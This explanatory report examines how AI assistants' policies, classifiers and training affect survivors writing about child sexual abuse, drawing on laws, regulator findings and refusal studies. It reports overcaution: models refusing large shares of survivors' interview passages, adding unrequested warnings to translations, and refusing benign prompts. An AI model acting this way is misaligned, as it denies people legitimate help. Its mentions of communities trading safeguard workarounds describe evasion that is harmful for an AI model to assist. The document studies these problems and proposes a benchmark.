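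**The police statement** fits OpenAI's exception well, because it is a personal account of harm and already needs a factual tone. The assistant can put the dates in order, correct the grammar and keep the survivor's words for the abuse. If investigators need more detail than a non-graphic account contains, the survivor would have to write those passages without the assistant's help, because OpenAI's ban applies in all circumstances and has no exception for evidence.

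Anthropic's policy also treats preparing legal documents for someone to sign or file as a high-risk use. A qualified person must review the document before the individual relies on it, and the individual must know that AI was involved. If an app like Darcy's ran on Claude, a lawyer or trained adviser might need to check each statement. A survivor at home can probably still ask for a grammar check of their own statement, because Anthropic exempts drafting that isn't the final high-risk product and a grammar check gives no legal advice.

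### ChatGPT's warnings about abuse material

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced warnings for people whose requests ChatGPT detects as attempts to find child sexual abuse material, according to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes*. The warnings explain the harm and the consequences and direct the person to help with stopping. OpenAI developed them with input from organisations that work to prevent child sexual abuse, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, and from academics, one of whom had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages.

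OpenAI also states in the announcement that it will remove the flagged conversation and pause the person's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. Kumari reports the same period in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. The company's Help Centre seems to leave more discretion, since it provides for suspension only in some cases and specifies no standard 24-hour period, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions or account closure, and Releasebot's copy of the announcement also mentions reports to the authorities.

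A survivor's testimony is not a request for CSAM, so under OpenAI's rules it should not trigger this warning. If a classifier flags it by mistake, the survivor receives a message written for a potential offender. According to Business Today, ChatGPT also hides the chat from the user's history, and the user can't reopen it, even if it contains a draft. A user whose account is suspended gets an email with the reason, the suspension's length and an appeal link, which is more explanation than the journaling user got in 2024. An appeal doesn't automatically restore access.

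The measures apply to personal accounts on the web and in the mobile apps, but not currently to Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces. A therapist who summarises a client's history in a Healthcare workspace would not see these warnings, but the client could see them after entering the same text in a personal account. OpenAI lists services for people affected by child sexual abuse alongside those for people who want to stop harmful behaviour, so a survivor who follows the links may find something useful.

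In the same announcement, OpenAI mentions guidance it commissioned with Anthropic and Google on how AI systems should respond when people disclose child sexual exploitation or abuse. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, published it for developers. The guidance isn't part of any company's usage rules, but all three companies evidently accept that a disclosure needs a different response from a request for abuse material.

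### Users under 18

OpenAI's rules for teenagers can also affect adult survivors. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has had a separate version for users aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections against explicit sexual and graphic content. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places people in this version if they state an age in that range or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The announcement doesn't list the signals behind the age estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether a 45-year-old who spends weeks drafting in a child's voice might be classified as under 18.

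In the December 2025 principles behind the teen version, OpenAI commits to putting teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and to encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of support. According to OpenAI's release notes, the assistant should also refuse to help conceal harm. When it sees a credible risk, it should encourage the teenager to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults and professionals. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager could therefore ask for an edit and be advised to talk to a parent.

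The same advice could be dangerous for a 16-year-old whose parent is the abuser. Under OpenAI's wording, a teacher or doctor also counts as a trusted adult, so the assistant could suggest one instead, but it would first have to notice who the abuser is. Parents with linked accounts can also receive safety notifications in what OpenAI calls limited high-risk situations. OpenAI limits what it shares in these notifications, but it does not state in its announcement whether a disclosure of abuse can trigger one, or what happens if it would go to the parent the teenager has just named as the abuser.

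## Why are the rules on sexual content about children so strict?

The companies' bans apply largely regardless of why someone is writing. They are broad partly because people ask assistants for sexualised text about children, and often present the request as fiction or roleplay.

### What people try to obtain

OpenAI described several such attempts in its September 2025 post on child exploitation. Some users tried to coax its models into writing stories that put minors in sexual or abusive situations. Others uploaded abuse images and asked for detailed descriptions, or uploaded them in the middle of a sexual roleplay. A ban on images alone would be too narrow because it would allow these descriptions, which are text about the abuse of a real child.

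OpenAI's post shows that the demand exists but gives no figures. Services on which users build and share chatbot characters provide better evidence of scale. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, cites an investigation of five such services by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. Graphika found more than 10,000 chatbots that presented as sexualised minors or took part in roleplay about them. One of the five services, Chub AI, had 11.3 million visits in January 2026, although that figure covers everything on the site.

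Some creators of these characters advertised them as working with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, though this doesn't prove that those models complied. Graphika also found communities whose members taught each other how to get around safeguards and gained status by doing so. If one person finds a loophole, many others can soon use it, so a company has to write its rules with that in mind.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that searches for abuse material online, has found similar characters on the open web. According to McGlynn and colleagues, one site gave users free time with chatbots that simulated the sexual abuse of children, then charged a subscription. The IWF also reports that AI-generated CSAM doubled in a year, according to the campaign group CARE in *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025). CARE cites the figure when discussing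 images, so it isn't evidence that written material grew as fast.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned four companies about July to September 2025 for *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Character.AI said it had received 1,527 user reports about child sexual exploitation and abuse that it confirmed as breaches of its terms. The other three companies had a combined 57. Chub AI had 47 of those and said they all concerned drawings. The other companies' counts don't separate text from images, and the smaller companies' low numbers may partly reflect how little they looked. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff, and neither checked the inputs and outputs of all its relevant models.

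The harm done by written material is less clear when no real child is involved. McGlynn and colleagues argue that abusive roleplay can desensitise users and let them rehearse abuse. This is plausible, but their search of more than 2,300 studies found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls, and half of those concerned a single product. Nobody seems to have good evidence on whether people who read or write such simulations become more likely to abuse a child. The case for strict rules is partly precautionary, because if the effect is real, children would be harmed while researchers gathered the evidence.

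### Bans and reports

OpenAI says that it bans any user who tries to generate or upload child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or child sexual exploitation material, and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. For fictional stories, it describes its reporting more narrowly, saying that it bans the accounts and reports them "when apparent CSAM is involved". A survivor whose text-only memoir is mistakenly flagged therefore mainly risks losing the account, though OpenAI's broader statements don't rule out a report.

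OpenAI's staff review text only after a classifier flags it. The company also watches for banned users who open new accounts. A survivor who was banned by mistake and opened another account would look like someone evading a ban.

The policy also affects people who use other companies' apps. When OpenAI detects a violation by an app's user, it tells the developer and gives them a chance to ban that user. If the problem persists and the developer doesn't fix it, OpenAI bans the developer. An app like Darcy's, which turned survivors' accounts into formal reports, could face such a ban if it ran on OpenAI's models. Its owner would have to choose between defending a user whose text they may never have read and protecting the whole service.

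Regulators also want companies to act quickly. eSafety criticised Nomi for relying on a seven-day suspension when users repeatedly asked for abuse material. It also identified a gap at Character.AI, which banned or suspended users when new abuse material appeared in the chatbot's output, but not when their own prompts referred to it. Both criticisms are reasonable for people who are seeking such material, because they have tried to get it even if the chatbot doesn't produce it.

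But a survivor's account is also in the prompt, so a company that punishes users for what they type has to distinguish that account from a request for abuse material. A company that acts only on outputs just has to judge what its own model wrote. The pressure on companies is also uneven, because US providers have a legal duty to report CSAM they find but appear to have no comparable duty towards survivors they wrongly turn away.

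### Survivor organisations

Organisations that work with survivors are among those asking for stronger safeguards. Bill Bondurant is chief technology officer of RAINN, which runs the US National Sexual Assault Hotline. In *AI Didn't Invent Sexual Abuse*, he argues that companies should design for safety from the start and governments should regulate them, because survivors suffer the harm long before market pressure corrects it. In the UK, the End Violence Against Women coalition wants the communications regulator's voluntary guidance on violence against women and girls to become mandatory.

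Survivors whose abusers photographed them have an especially direct interest in strict rules. If a stranger uploads one of those images and an assistant describes it, the description is another record of their abuse. They may accept a chatbot that refuses too often if it prevents this.

None of this supports refusing memoirs. Bondurant discusses deepfakes, grooming and automated harassment, but not survivors' writing, and he credits technology with connecting survivors to support. But he also argues that features that increase anonymity predictably increase the risk of abuse, which conflicts with the NSVRC respondents' wish for anonymity. Privacy can let someone write about abuse for the first time, but it can also protect a person looking for abuse material.

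### The law on written accounts

In the United States, the federal child pornography statutes cover visual depictions. Text comes under obscenity law, which is much narrower. Under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest, describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and, taken as a whole, lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

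Prosecutors have still used obscenity law against written stories. Thomas Arthur's website held more than 25,000 erotic stories when the FBI investigated him, according to the Fifth Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court. The charges included five counts of using an interactive computer service to transport obscene matter and one of running a business that sold or transferred it. Other counts concerned images. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyer, Haygood (2023), stressed that the stories were text-only. The Fifth Circuit affirmed the judgment in part and reversed it in part. Arthur later challenged his sentence, but the court held that it was not grossly disproportionate (Counsel Stack, *United States v. Arthur*).

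A memoir is very different from Arthur's website. A serious account of a crime against its author has obvious literary or social value, and a restrained one wouldn't be patently offensive. The law on private journals is less settled. In 2003 an Ohio appeals court threw out the obscenity conviction of a man sentenced to seven years in prison over his own journal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obscenity Conviction Thrown Out*. It left the constitutional question to the trial court. The man was on probation for an earlier child pornography offence, so his case is weak evidence of how prosecutors would treat a survivor.

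More recently, in August 2026, another federal appeals court held that the Constitution protected a man's possession at home of obscene AI-generated images of minors, according to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). It would be strange if a notebook had less protection than those images. But a survivor who pastes a journal entry into a chatbot sends it over the internet to a company. Arthur's case shows that transporting obscene text that way can be a separate offence, though the risk is remote if the entry isn't graphic.

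Canada's Criminal Code includes some written material in its definition of "child sexual abuse and exploitation material", the term that replaced "child pornography" in October 2025. It also provides a defence for work that has a legitimate purpose, such as art or education, and poses no undue risk to children. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on possession but exempted written work that a person creates alone and keeps solely for personal use. This exemption should protect a private journal, although the court had no reason to consider whether a journal shared with a chatbot is still private. In 2020, the novelist Yvan Godbout was acquitted in Quebec over a horror novel that included a father's abuse of his daughter. Memoirists could take some comfort from the acquittal, but Godbout had to go through a criminal prosecution to get it.

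Australia's rules on abuse material also cover text. In February 2026 a New South Wales court found Lauren Mastrosa guilty of three child abuse material offences over an erotic novel whose heroine is 18 but behaves like a toddler. According to The Independent's *‘Offensive’ erotic novel constitutes child sex abuse material, judge rules*, Judge Bree Chisholm found that the book implied the character was a child, especially in its sexual scenes, despite repeated references to her age. Mastrosa's barrister said she had meant to write an erotic book and had made a mistake.

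In April, Judge Chisholm recorded a conviction against Mastrosa, imposed an 18-month community corrections order and put her on the Child Protection Register for eight years (Bolza, *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book*). Only 21 advance readers had received the book. Mastrosa appealed against the conviction and the sentence. The District Court was due to hear the case in June (Bolza, *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book*), so the April result may not be final.

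The judge objected to several chapters of highly sexualised writing about a young girl. A memoir that mentions the abuse only briefly has little in common with that. A graphic memoir would be closer to what the judge objected to, although New South Wales law requires courts to consider literary merit when they decide whether material is offensive. The case also shows that a harmless intention doesn't necessarily protect an author.

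In England and Wales, the offences that cover indecent images of children didn't apply to text alone as of March 2026, according to McGlynn and colleagues. Two other offences might apply to text. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 prohibits publishing material that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers, and a court has applied it to an online conversation between two people. The Act has a defence for literature that serves the public good. Section 127 of the Communications Act 2003 prohibits sending obscene, indecent or grossly offensive messages over a public network, even if nobody receives them. The sender must intend the message to be obscene or know that a reasonable person would see it that way.

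McGlynn and colleagues think section 127 should apply to a user who takes part in an obscene roleplay with a chatbot. They don't discuss testimony, but the section has no defence for literature, so a very graphic memoir chapter pasted into a chat window might fall within its wording. A prosecution seems very unlikely, since they expect few even for roleplay. They also want a review of the criminal law to consider restricting chats that "reproduce, normalise and risk legitimising" abuse. Lawmakers would have to define "reproduce" carefully, because a memoir also reproduces abuse in the sense of recounting it.

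A non-graphic memoir therefore seems safe in all four countries. But a company that serves all four has good reason to write one rule that satisfies the strictest country's law. This helps explain why an assistant built in the United States may refuse text that no US prosecutor would pursue.

### Why testing is legally difficult

Developers normally test safeguards by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI points out that it can't do this with CSAM, even simulated, because US law forbids possessing or creating it. The company has supported a New York bill that would give legal protection to responsible work on detecting and reporting such material. eSafety criticised Chub AI and Nomi for not red-teaming all their models, though it accepted that small companies may lack the skills, money or staff.

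In November 2025 the UK government proposed a legal defence for authorised people who test whether AI systems can produce CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). Without it, developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy", according to the speech introducing the change in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). CARE expected the technology industry and child protection charities to do the testing. Under the proposal, no one could rely on the defence until ministers made regulations. The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April.

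A company that can't safely test where its safeguard fails will tend to leave a wide margin of safety. This is a good reason for caution with graphic text, but a weaker one for text alone in the United States, where the child pornography statutes cover visual depictions. Testers who got a model to write sexualised stories could still create obscene material, however.

The law is no excuse for companies that fail to test whether their assistants wrongly refuse to help with survivors' non-graphic accounts of abuse. A tester can ask an assistant to correct the grammar in sentences like "My stepfather sexually abused me from the age of eight", which are legal to write and possess.

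### The argument from false claims

Anyone can type "this happened to me", and an assistant can't check whether it did. If a company told its model to relax the ban for survivors, people who wanted abuse material could pose as survivors, and communities like the ones Graphika found would probably spread the method. The ban would then stop only people who hadn't heard about the exception. On this argument, the assistant has to apply the ban even when a survivor's claim is true.

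McGlynn and colleagues raise a related concern about xAI's chatbot Grok, which is instructed to assume good intent and refuse only when a user clearly intends to do something prohibited. They think this works badly for requests about stalking and grooming, because people who want help with either may hide their reasons. An assistant that accepts any stated purpose will help people who lie about theirs.

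Nobody seems to know how often people falsely claim to be survivors. OpenAI's list of tactics includes fiction, roleplay and uploaded images but doesn't mention such claims, though someone has probably tried making one. The argument doesn't depend on how common they are now, because an exception for survivors would give people a reason to lie.

Asking survivors for proof would not solve the problem. Many have never told anyone about the abuse, so they have no police report or court record to show. A company that required proof would exclude the people most likely to be writing about the abuse for the first time.

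A better reply is that permission should depend on the text the assistant produces. The assistant could then help anyone write an account that names the abuse without sexualising the child, and it would refuse to produce a sexualised account for anyone, including a survivor. A user would therefore gain nothing by falsely claiming to be a survivor.

The table shows how this works for five requests.

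| Request | What a survivor gets | What an impostor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the tenses in a restrained chapter | A cleaner chapter | A cleaner copy of their own restrained text |
| Put non-graphic notes in date order | A timeline | A list of events they made up |
| Summarise a graphic journal entry in plain terms | A page to show a therapist | Something less explicit than what they typed |
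| Polish a graphic passage | A better account of what happened | Better-written abuse material |
| Invent sexual detail to fill a gap in memory | False testimony | New abuse material |

The judge in the Mastrosa case reasoned in a similar way. She judged the novel by how it portrayed its heroine, even though it gave her age as 18. A sexualised passage should likewise be judged by its content, even if it is called a memoir. But under the same approach, the subject of abuse doesn't make a restrained passage about a child more suspicious.

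The reply is convincing for restrained text, though "nothing" is a slight overstatement. Someone with a sexual interest in children might seek out even a plain statement that abuse occurred. But they can already find such statements in published memoirs and news reports, so an assistant adds very little by correcting the grammar of another one.

An exception for survivors fails for graphic drafts. A survivor and an impostor can submit the same passage, and a rule based only on the text applies to both, so any exception that helps the survivor also helps the impostor. This is true even if the survivor included graphic detail because that is what happened, or because a police officer needed specifics. The survivor has to revise such a passage alone or with a human editor.

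Text can also be dangerous without being sexual. A truthful memoir often explains how the abuser won the family's trust and kept the child quiet. Editing that account gives an abuser little that isn't already in published books. But if the user then asks the assistant to turn the story into general methods, the answer could help someone abuse a child. A test for sexualisation would miss such an answer, so the assistant also needs the separate rule against helping with grooming.

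Long conversations are harder still. An assistant might help with a chapter over 40 messages, each asking for slightly more detail than the last. If it compares each request only with its previous reply, every step looks small, and it can end up writing something it would have refused at the start. McGlynn and colleagues criticise a similar weakness in companion chatbots, which companies design to continue a user's story instead of interrupting it. The assistant has to judge the whole text so far by the standard it used for the first message.

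Survivors often start with a vague draft and add more as they remember it or feel able to write it down, so gradual escalation doesn't prove bad faith. A more useful sign is who supplies the detail. A survivor typically adds what they remember and asks for help with the prose, whereas someone seeking abuse material needs the assistant to invent the detail. An impostor could type the details too, but would get back only an edit of their own words. If the text becomes graphic, the assistant has to stop editing it for either person, and a survivor who has been working with the assistant for an hour may not understand why.

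## Why do safety systems mistake testimony for abuse material, and how often?

A rule that permits non-graphic testimony helps survivors only if the software can tell testimony from abuse material, and the two share much of their vocabulary. If a woman writes that her stepfather sexually abused her when she was eight, her sentence mentions a child, a relative and a sexual crime. A request for a sexualised story may mention the same things. They differ in how they treat the child and in what the writer wants done with the text, both of which are harder to detect than words.

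### Categories that fit testimony

Classifier developers start from written definitions of what the classifier should catch. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* collected 174 such definitions from 17 classifiers, benchmarks and policies. Of the 144 clear enough to sort, 104 described the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None covered harm that another person did to the user. A user's report of being abused therefore matches either no category or one meant for other cases.

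Some safety systems define prohibited content broadly enough to include survivors' testimony. Llama Guard, Meta's open classifier, has a category for responses that "contain, describe, enable, encourage, or endorse the sexual abuse of children". An edited memoir chapter that describes such abuse fits this definition, however restrained it is. Llama Guard's category for other sex crimes covers only responses that enable, encourage or endorse them. Applied literally, these definitions would allow a plain account of rape at 25 but block an equally plain account of rape at nine. Google's filter for sexually explicit content in Gemini covers references to sexual acts, which could include almost any honest sentence about sexual abuse.

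Some systems use narrower definitions that don't fit a survivor's account. OpenAI's moderation tool defines sexual content as content meant to arouse, and NVIDIA's Aegis classifier covers text that assists, encourages or engages in sexual activity involving a minor. But a classifier learns from labelled examples and cannot tell for certain what a writer meant. In practice, it may therefore flag more text than a narrow definition covers, or less than a broad one does.

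A classifier may also have less context than a human reader would want. Anthropic can run several classifiers on a conversation at once, each for a specific type of harm. If a company runs a classifier on single messages, the classifier may score the sixth paragraph of a chapter without the opening message, in which the user explained that the chapter was about their own childhood.

Some filters act before the assistant processes a message. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) records Microsoft's Azure filter rejecting a question about hunting down a human before OpenAI's o4-mini could answer. The question came from a benchmark of unsafe requests, so the block was probably right. But such a filter could also stop a survivor's message before the assistant could ask what the text was for.

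### What training rewards

During training, a model is rewarded every time it refuses to write sexualised text about a child. If the training data contain few survivors' requests paired with good edits, words such as "child" and "abused" appear mostly alongside rewarded refusals, and the model can score well by declining whenever they occur. Training doesn't penalise this mistake until someone adds examples in which helping is the better reply. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which too many safety examples made a model refuse harmless requests.

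Models' descriptions of their own rules can be just as blunt. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule on sexual violence was to refuse any request that "depicts, describes, or promotes" it, with no exceptions. That rule would exclude testimony, journalism and most court reporting. But a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what it does, and DeepSeek-V3.1 may well be more lenient in practice.

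Training can greatly change how often a model refuses. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates after each late stage of training for Apertus 1.5, a pair of open Swiss models. The test used the hard part of OR-Bench, a collection of mostly harmless requests that sound dangerous. The smaller model refused 3.6% of the prompts after training on example conversations and 7.6% after reinforcement learning. After direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, it refused 79.0%. The finished model refused 81.5%. The larger model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%.

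Xu and colleagues treat only the trend as meaningful because some of those prompts deserve a refusal. The prompts also aren't specifically about child abuse. Still, both models' average scores on the other tests rose over the same stages, so a developer who looked only at that average would have seen a better model and missed the jump in refusals.

Users experience such a change all at once when a company replaces one model with another, as Darcy's users did in May 2025. Smaller shifts are common. According to the LessWrong post *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The extra refusals were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Of these, trafficking is the closest to child sexual abuse because it also has victims who need to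 describe what happened.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The share of flags that are mistakes depends heavily on how rare offenders are among people who mention child sexual abuse. No company appears to have published that figure, so every number in this example is invented.

Suppose 1,000,000 conversations mention child sexual abuse and 1% of them, or 10,000, seek sexualised text. The other 990,000 come from survivors, parents, students, reporters and anyone else with a legitimate reason. The company can set its classifier to act on fairly low scores or only on high ones.

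| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real attempts caught | 95% | 80% |
| Share of other conversations wrongly flagged | 5% | 1% |
| Right flags | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Wrong flags | 49,500 | 9,900 |
| Real attempts missed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 45% |

With the lower threshold, the classifier correctly classifies 95% of the conversations in each group, but about five in six of its flags are wrong because there are 99 times as many innocent conversations as real attempts. The stricter threshold removes 39,600 wrong flags but misses 1,500 more real attempts, so it avoids about 26 wrong flags for each extra miss.

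Whether that is a good trade depends on what a flag does. If it only sends the conversation to a human reviewer, the company might keep the lower threshold and pay people to read 59,000 conversations. If it blocks the reply and suspends the account, 49,500 mistakes are very hard to defend. The extra misses matter too, although the assistant may still refuse to produce abuse material when the classifier misses a request for it.

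These figures depend heavily on the assumption that 1% of conversations seek sexualised text. If 10% did, the same classifier at the lower threshold would produce 95,000 correct flags and 45,000 mistaken ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be correct. If a company tested its classifier on a set in which half the examples were forbidden, the results would look excellent, but they wouldn't show how many flags would be mistaken once the public used the product.

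The 5% error rate is also an average, which can hide a higher rate for survivors. If 20,000 of the innocent conversations contained testimony, and the classifier wrongly flagged 20% of those because they most resemble what it is meant to catch, it would wrongly flag 4,000 conversations with survivors. The overall rate would still be 5% if it wrongly flagged 4.7% of the other innocent conversations. The company could accurately report 5% without knowing that the rate for survivors was four times as high.

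Writing a memoir also takes many sessions. If a classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each session, a survivor who works through 30 sessions has a 26% chance of being flagged at least once. At 5%, the chance is 79%. These figures treat each session as independent, but chapters in the same style will tend to get similar scores. The classifier would more likely flag a minority of survivors repeatedly and never flag the rest.

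Adding a category for disclosures would also produce many false positives. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* gives the example of a child who writes that their father yelled at them. Children often say this, and a classifier sensitive enough to catch real disclosures would flag thousands of ordinary complaints. In the systems audited for the paper, a classifier's flag is also used only to block, filter or refuse. A system that correctly recognised a disclosure could therefore still suppress it, so developers would need to build a different response for the new category to help.

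### Interviews with survivors of firearm violence

The most detailed measurement of refusals on survivors' own words comes from a study of firearm violence, not child sexual abuse. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do qualitative coding, which means labelling the themes in interviews. They used interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence in the Washington, DC, area, with transcripts averaging about 11,500 words. One of the researchers had interviewed the men between 2013 and 2015, after a trauma centre admitted them with violent injuries.

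They ran two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, on university computers to protect the men's privacy. In a typical prompt, they told the model that it was an African American studies anthropologist analysing interviews to understand the experiences of gun violence survivors, then asked it to list the themes in an excerpt. Across 118 experiments, they varied the anthropologist's description, the stated purpose, the wording of the task and how they divided the transcripts. The excerpts were usually no longer than a paragraph, though the smaller model sometimes received a whole interview.

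On average, the models refused 44% of requests per experiment, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so refusal rates of about 20% and nearly 70% would both be unremarkable. The stated research purpose evidently did not prevent refusals.

The most common reason the models gave was that the men's accounts of the violence were too graphic. In some replies, the models declined to promote or glorify violence, or to sexualise survivors, although nobody had asked them to do either. A racial slur in a transcript almost always led to a refusal, even though the men weren't using it as an insult. Passages about sex and race, both central subjects of the original interviews, also often led to refusals. The researchers sorted the reasons by keyword search, so the breakdown is rough, and one refusal could count under several headings. For some of the men, the models ignored up to 65% of what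 they had described.

The best runs still found all 11 main themes that human coders had identified, and the share of refusals had almost no correlation with the quality of the results. A theme that recurs across 21 interviews can still be found when many passages are lost. This doesn't hold for a memoir, where each paragraph matters and no other source contains it.

The study shows that a model can treat a victim's description of violence as if it promoted violence, even when the request gives a good reason for the work. But the 44% figure can't be applied to memoirs about childhood abuse, because the interviews were with adults about shootings and other violence, the task was to list themes, and the models were small and came from a single family that Zhu and colleagues describe as relatively cautious. A commercial assistant in late 2026 is far more capable and might refuse much less, or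 its separate filters might block more.

### Court rulings about sexual crimes

A Swiss study is closer in subject. Staff at Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court use language models to translate and summarise documents, and Wuhrmann and colleagues built a test from public criminal rulings. From 648 passages that each contained at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms, they kept the 100 that a panel of models ranked as most severe. Of these, 89% fell into a category for sexual content or minors, which doesn't separate child victims from adult ones. They turned the 100 passages into 5,200 requests in four languages and sent each request three times to five open models.

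OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7% of the summaries and 7.0% of the translations. Llama 3.3 70B refused about 7% of each, and the other three models refused almost none. Counting only refusals would miss other interference with the text. Google's Gemma 4 31B rarely refused, but it added a warning or caveat about the content to 26.5% of its translations.

These passages are harder cases than most of what survivors write. Many describe offences in detail, and OpenAI's published rules forbid an assistant from returning a graphic passage about a child, even as a translation, so some of the refusals were correct by the developer's own standard. Wuhrmann and colleagues warn against treating the rates as failure rates in everyday use, and regard refusing such content as expected behaviour outside the courts.

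The excluded passages may be more informative for a survivor writing a non-graphic chapter. Refusals and disclaimers on summaries clustered among the most severe passages and became rare after roughly the first 100. The remaining passages also contained words from the list, so a single alarming word evidently wasn't enough to trigger a refusal or disclaimer. This is encouraging for non-graphic testimony, but the milder passages included insults and drug cases as well as sexual crimes.

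Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27% of the variation in results to randomness in how a model generates its replies, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. The output language also mattered, with Llama refusing 13.6% of translations into one language and 1.9% into another. After one refusal or one good edit, a survivor may be wrong to assume that the assistant will always respond the same way.

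Wuhrmann and colleagues also tried to measure sanitisation, which is close to what a survivor experiences as a softened rewrite. The ratings from their three judging models didn't agree consistently, so they dropped the measure. The study closest to survivors' subject matter therefore gives no rate for sanitisation, the failure survivors are least likely to notice.

### Over-refusal tests and company figures

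Researchers have tested for over-refusal in general since at least 2024. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts that sound unsafe but are harmless, and OR-Bench has more than 80,000 software-generated ones. Wuhrmann and colleagues call XSTest largely solved but note that current models still refuse a hard subset of OR-Bench. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses parts of both and sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. The last label is useful here because it can capture deflections.

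Recent models can still refuse harmless requests at very high rates in fields that developers guard closely. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts. In its baseline condition, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. There were only 12 benign prompts, each run five times, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Refusal rates could also depend heavily on how the prompts were framed. Across the whole set, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% in the baseline condition and 86.7% under one alternative framing.

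Companies' own figures, published in system cards that describe a model's abilities and safety tests, are much lower. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gave a refusal rate of 0.08% for benign requests on sensitive topics. For child safety, *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview refused 0.04% of benign prompts, compared with 0.67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

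The June 2026 card, reproduced in *claude fable 5*, is more mixed. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal in several areas and "room for improvement in some areas of child safety", but doesn't specify there whether the model helped too much or too little. The company largely fixed the problem by changing the standing instructions it gives the model on claude.ai, though apps that give the same model their own instructions wouldn't automatically get that fix. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as having among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

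Rates of 0.04% and 91.7% can both be accurate, because they depend on which prompts the tester chose. In the August 2025 card, Anthropic calls its test prompts "known benign requests", which suggests fairly clear cases. A parent's question about the warning signs of grooming would be a clear case. A memoir chapter that names a rape is much closer to the boundary, so results from clear cases would be weak evidence of how a model handles it. A low rate for the model also leaves out anything that a separate classifier blocks.

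Appeals against account bans are weak evidence of how often safety systems mistake testimony for abuse material. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals between July and December 2025 and reversed about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3%, but these figures cover bans of every kind. A low reversal rate could mean that few bans were mistaken, or that reviewers tended to repeat the original mistake. The count also leaves out survivors who are too ashamed to appeal.

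### Do models follow their developers' rules?

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their developers' own rules, which general over-refusal benchmarks don't do. It split published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 separate statements and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each. It then ran 16 models from six companies on the prompts and used other models to judge whether each reply complied with the rules.

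Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with its own developer's rules 84% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash with its developer's rules 64% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues report 74% for GPT-4.1 in their results but 79% in their introduction. Among the larger models, newer versions tended to comply less than older ones, so updates don't reliably improve compliance. These aren't rates for ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to vary in difficulty. Companies have since replaced all three models.

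The averages also cover everything from political balance to optimism, so they don't measure how well a model applies OpenAI's exception for "personal harm anecdotes". Ahmed and colleagues found that when a rule was ambiguous, the judging models sometimes marked a reply as a violation even though it followed the spirit of the rule. The word "anecdote" could easily cause that problem when a judging model assesses a long memoir chapter.

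### A test that would measure survivors' writing

None of these studies measures how well assistants help survivors with their writing, and no published benchmark appears to do so. The Apertus developers ran a dedicated test for child sexual abuse, but they checked only whether their models refused people with harmful aims. A suitable test wouldn't be especially hard to build, at least for non-graphic text.

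A test could begin with short, invented passages that name the abuse plainly but give no further detail. The tester would then vary one feature at a time. The speaker could be a survivor, a ghostwriter working for one, a novelist or someone who gives no explanation. The form could be a memoir, a poem, a journal, a story or a police statement. The task could be to correct the grammar, put events in order, summarise, translate or comment. These options give 100 combinations, and ten passages for each would make 1,000 requests.

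Each passage also needs a matched version about a different crime, with the same length and structure. For example, the stepfather might beat the child instead of sexually abusing them. If an assistant refused 9% of the original passages and 2% of the matched versions (again, invented figures), about seven percentage points would be due to the sexual nature of the abuse and the rest to general caution about violence.

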